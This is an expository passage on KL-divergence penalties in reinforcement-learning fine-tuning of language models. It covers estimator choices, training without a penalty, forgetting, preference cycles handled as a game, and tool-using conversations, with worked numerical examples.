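Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using K1 in the loss led to the most KL divergence at a given reward, as expected from a method with no penalty. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar results. The policy stayed close to π0, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

A further experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two policies started far apart. The correct token-level gradient reduced the reverse KL, but using the K3 estimator in the loss barely reduced it. Gradients that included each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster than the token-level gradient did.

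Shah and colleagues found a difference even in ordinary reward training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with penalty weights (β) from 0.05 to 1. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, with relative gains of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama also scored higher with K1 in the reward, but its relative gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%).

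Comparing the methods at the same β doesn't fully separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effect of its strength. In the example with two stories, K3 in the loss gives a gradient twice as large as the correct one, and both methods did worse in these experiments as β grew. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show more clearly how much of the gain came from using the correct gradient.

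Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, which biases the gradients of all four methods. In experiments with this delay, Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 in the loss by the ratio of the current policy's token probability to that of the older policy. The derivative of this ratio accounts for how updating the policy changes the frequency of each token, which K3's own gradient omits. The correction matters most when π has made a token much rarer than π0 does. If π gives a token probability 0.0001 and π0 gives it 0.1, uncorrected K3 weights the token by −999 in the gradient, whereas the log-ratio is −6.9. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of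 K2, which is correct for each token when the samples come from the current policy. Both methods restore the reverse KL as the target for each token.

### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* removes the KL term. Its stated reason is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so a restriction designed for RLHF is unnecessary. It also replaces the learned reward with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is much less need to guard against reward errors.

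*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B without the KL penalty and raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from near 0% to 50%. DeepSeek had earlier reached 47% with the same base model, using twice as many training steps. A plain GRPO baseline reached 30%, and *DAPO* attributes the improvement to changes in clipping, sampling, token weighting and the treatment of overlong answers. It doesn't separately test removing the penalty, so the result shows that training can work well without one, but not that removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, also drops the penalty.

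Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001). They argue that the case for removing it applies mostly to base models. Their starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and could already write coherent reasoning, so staying near it had some value. They found that without a penalty the policy's entropy fell sharply early in training. The penalty reduced this fall, as did looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus.

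It is hard to explain from the Gibbs formula why such a small penalty matters. At β = 0.0001, 1,000 nats of divergence lower the objective by only 0.1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by e^10,000, which effectively restricts it to correct answers. The penalty probably matters more for how the policy changes during training. For example, when all the responses in a group are correct, the reward part of GRPO's gradient is zero, and only the penalty contributes to the update.

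Liu and colleagues also found that the KL term could dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference. They periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one and restarted the optimiser. Programming scores fell sharply when they continued the first run, and a reset restored progress. Over eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues note that the starting model often formatted its puzzle answers wrongly, so part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the format.

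After the first reset, the researchers kept the same training set-up, and validation scores continued to improve. But they had also restarted the optimiser, so even this run doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference. Later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of responses per prompt. Each reset changes the objective's target, because the penalty then pulls the policy towards the latest reference instead of the original model.

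### Closeness without a penalty

Training can also stay near its starting point without any KL term. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO run without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept their earlier abilities much better and stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence.

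GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it samples from the current policy and learns from wrong answers. Further experiments tested which difference mattered. A version of GRPO that sampled from the current policy but ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to keep the model close to where it started, because training can only reinforce answers the model already produces.

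The theorem covers rewards of 0 or 1. Among policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest reverse KL from π0 is π0 restricted to correct answers. If π0 is right 25% of the time, that KL is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Supervised training on one correct answer that π0 gives 1% of the time would lead to a policy with a KL of 4.6 nats. By the theorem, policy gradient converges under certain conditions to the closest correct policy that the model can represent. The Gibbs formula approaches the same policy as β goes to zero.

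The argument idealises each update as a full reweighting of the policy's own answers, but ordinary gradient steps may not preserve the odds between correct answers. Suppose π0 gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.5. The policy closest to π0 that gives only correct answers keeps the odds at 4 to 1. If training instead takes small, exact gradient steps on a separate softmax score for each answer, the odds reach about 30 to 1 by the time 99% of answers are correct. Training reinforces the more likely answer more because it appears more often.

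The resulting KL divergence is 0.76 nats, compared with 0.64 for the closest equally accurate policy. A trained policy can therefore stay close to π0 in KL and still lose much of π0's variety. The same mechanism may explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model usually converged on the number it was already more likely to produce, even though both numbers earned the same reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues also report that the forward KL on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. In a small image-classification problem, forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL. Forward KL explained 71% in their language models. Supervised training on the closest correct distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning in the image problem, which supports the view that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm.

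*RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* finds that models forget more when fine-tuning shifts them further from the base model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. It does not explain why, or establish whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The pattern may not hold for RLHF in general, since Ouyang and colleagues found that even a hundredfold increase in the KL coefficient β did not fully reverse their model's drops in performance on standard benchmarks.

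### When no reward fits the preferences

Suppose people prefer story a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 60%. Under Bradley-Terry, each preference requires a reward gap of 0.405 in favour of the preferred story. Around the cycle, these gaps would add up to 1.216, but the differences between three fixed rewards always add up to zero, so no reward function can fit all three preferences.

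The learned rewards then depend on which pairs people compare. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the stories equal rewards, and the Gibbs policy stays at π0. If π0 instead gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and people compare stories drawn from it, they see a more often, so the fit depends mostly on how b and c do against a. The reward for c is then about 0.16 higher than for a, and the reward for b is about 0.16 lower than for a. At β = 0.02, the Gibbs policy produces c 99.9% of the time, although people prefer b to c.

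Munos and colleagues (2023) and Ye and colleagues (2024) replace the reward with a game between two policies. Let P(π1 ≻ π2) be the probability that a person prefers a response from π1 to one from π2. For each prompt, the value of the game is

P(π1 ≻ π2) − β · KL(π1‖π0) + β · KL(π2‖π0).

The first player maximises this value and the second minimises it, so each wants to win while staying close to π0. Wu and colleagues credit these two papers with showing that the game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. That policy satisfies

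π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp( P(a ≻ π*) / β ) / Z(x).

This is the Gibbs formula with a response's win rate against π* in place of its reward. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula is a fixed-point equation that usually has to be solved numerically.

For the cycle, the win rates against a policy with probabilities π_a, π_b and π_c are

P(a ≻ π) = 0.5 + 0.1 · (π_b − π_c),
P(b ≻ π) = 0.5 + 0.1 · (π_c − π_a),
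P(c ≻ π) = 0.5 + 0.1 · (π_a − π_b).

If π0 is uniform, the solution is easy to check. At one third each, every story wins half the time, so the exponentials are equal and the policy stays uniform at any β. With the uneven reference, the equilibrium moves:

| Policy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference π0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

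Story c gains because it beats the common story a. But as c becomes more common, b does better, so no story takes over. As β approaches zero, each story's probability approaches one third.

The game and the reward objective have different optimal policies even when Bradley-Terry holds. Suppose people prefer one of two stories 60% of the time and π0 gives both stories equal probability. The stories' win rates differ by 0.1 whatever policy they are compared against, so the equilibrium odds in favor of the preferred story are e^(0.1/β). At β = 0.02 these odds are 148 to 1, compared with about 640 million to 1 under the reward objective. The same β therefore gives a different effective penalty strength in each objective.

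### Tools and conversations

The bandit description also fails when tools or users add text before the reward arrives. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes reinforcement learning on sequences of tool calls. For its knowledge-work model, the task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. The score used for training, which subtracts penalties for faults in the output, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, so about half of its gain came from avoiding penalties.

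To describe such an interaction, let h_k be everything written before the model's k-th response a_k, including replies from tools and users. The objective becomes

E[ R ] − β · E[ Σ_k log( π(a_k|h_k) / π0(a_k|h_k) ) ],

where R is the reward for the whole interaction. The penalty remains well defined without a model of the tool or user. The probability of an interaction is the product of the probabilities of the model's responses and of the replies. For a given history and response, a reply has the same probability whether π or π0 wrote the response, so the reply probabilities cancel in the ratio. Only the model's own tokens remain.

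Training code should leave tool output out of the log-ratio, because the probabilities a language model assigns to those tokens only measure how well it predicts the tool's output and don't determine what the tool returns.

The best policy does change. The model can choose whether to call a tool, but not what the tool returns. Its value for a response, Q(h,a), is therefore an ordinary average over possible replies:

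Q(h,a) = E_reply[ V(h′) ],  V(h) = β · log Σ_a π0(a|h) · exp( Q(h,a)/β ),

where h′ is the history after the reply. After the last response, Q is the expected reward. The best policy is proportional to π0(a|h) · exp(Q(h,a)/β), and one can compute it by working backwards from the end.

Suppose a direct answer earns 0.6, and a tool call earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β = 0.1. The tool call's expected reward is 0.5, so the best policy answers directly 73% of the time. Reweighting the probability of each complete interaction by exp(R/β) instead puts the tool call at 96%, because it also raises the probability of the tool result that earns 1, which the model can't control.

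Later choices also affect the value of earlier ones. If the model can still give the direct answer after a bad tool result, and π0 always does so, the tool call is worth 0.8. The best policy then calls the tool 88% of the time. A bandit cannot represent this, because it assigns the first response a fixed reward whatever the policy does next.

When a task takes several steps, a learner has to estimate how tools and users respond as well as how people judge the outcome, and the histories it sees depend on its own policy. Zhao and colleagues' extension of KL-UCB to several steps covers this kind of problem, but only under the stronger assumption of Bellman completeness.
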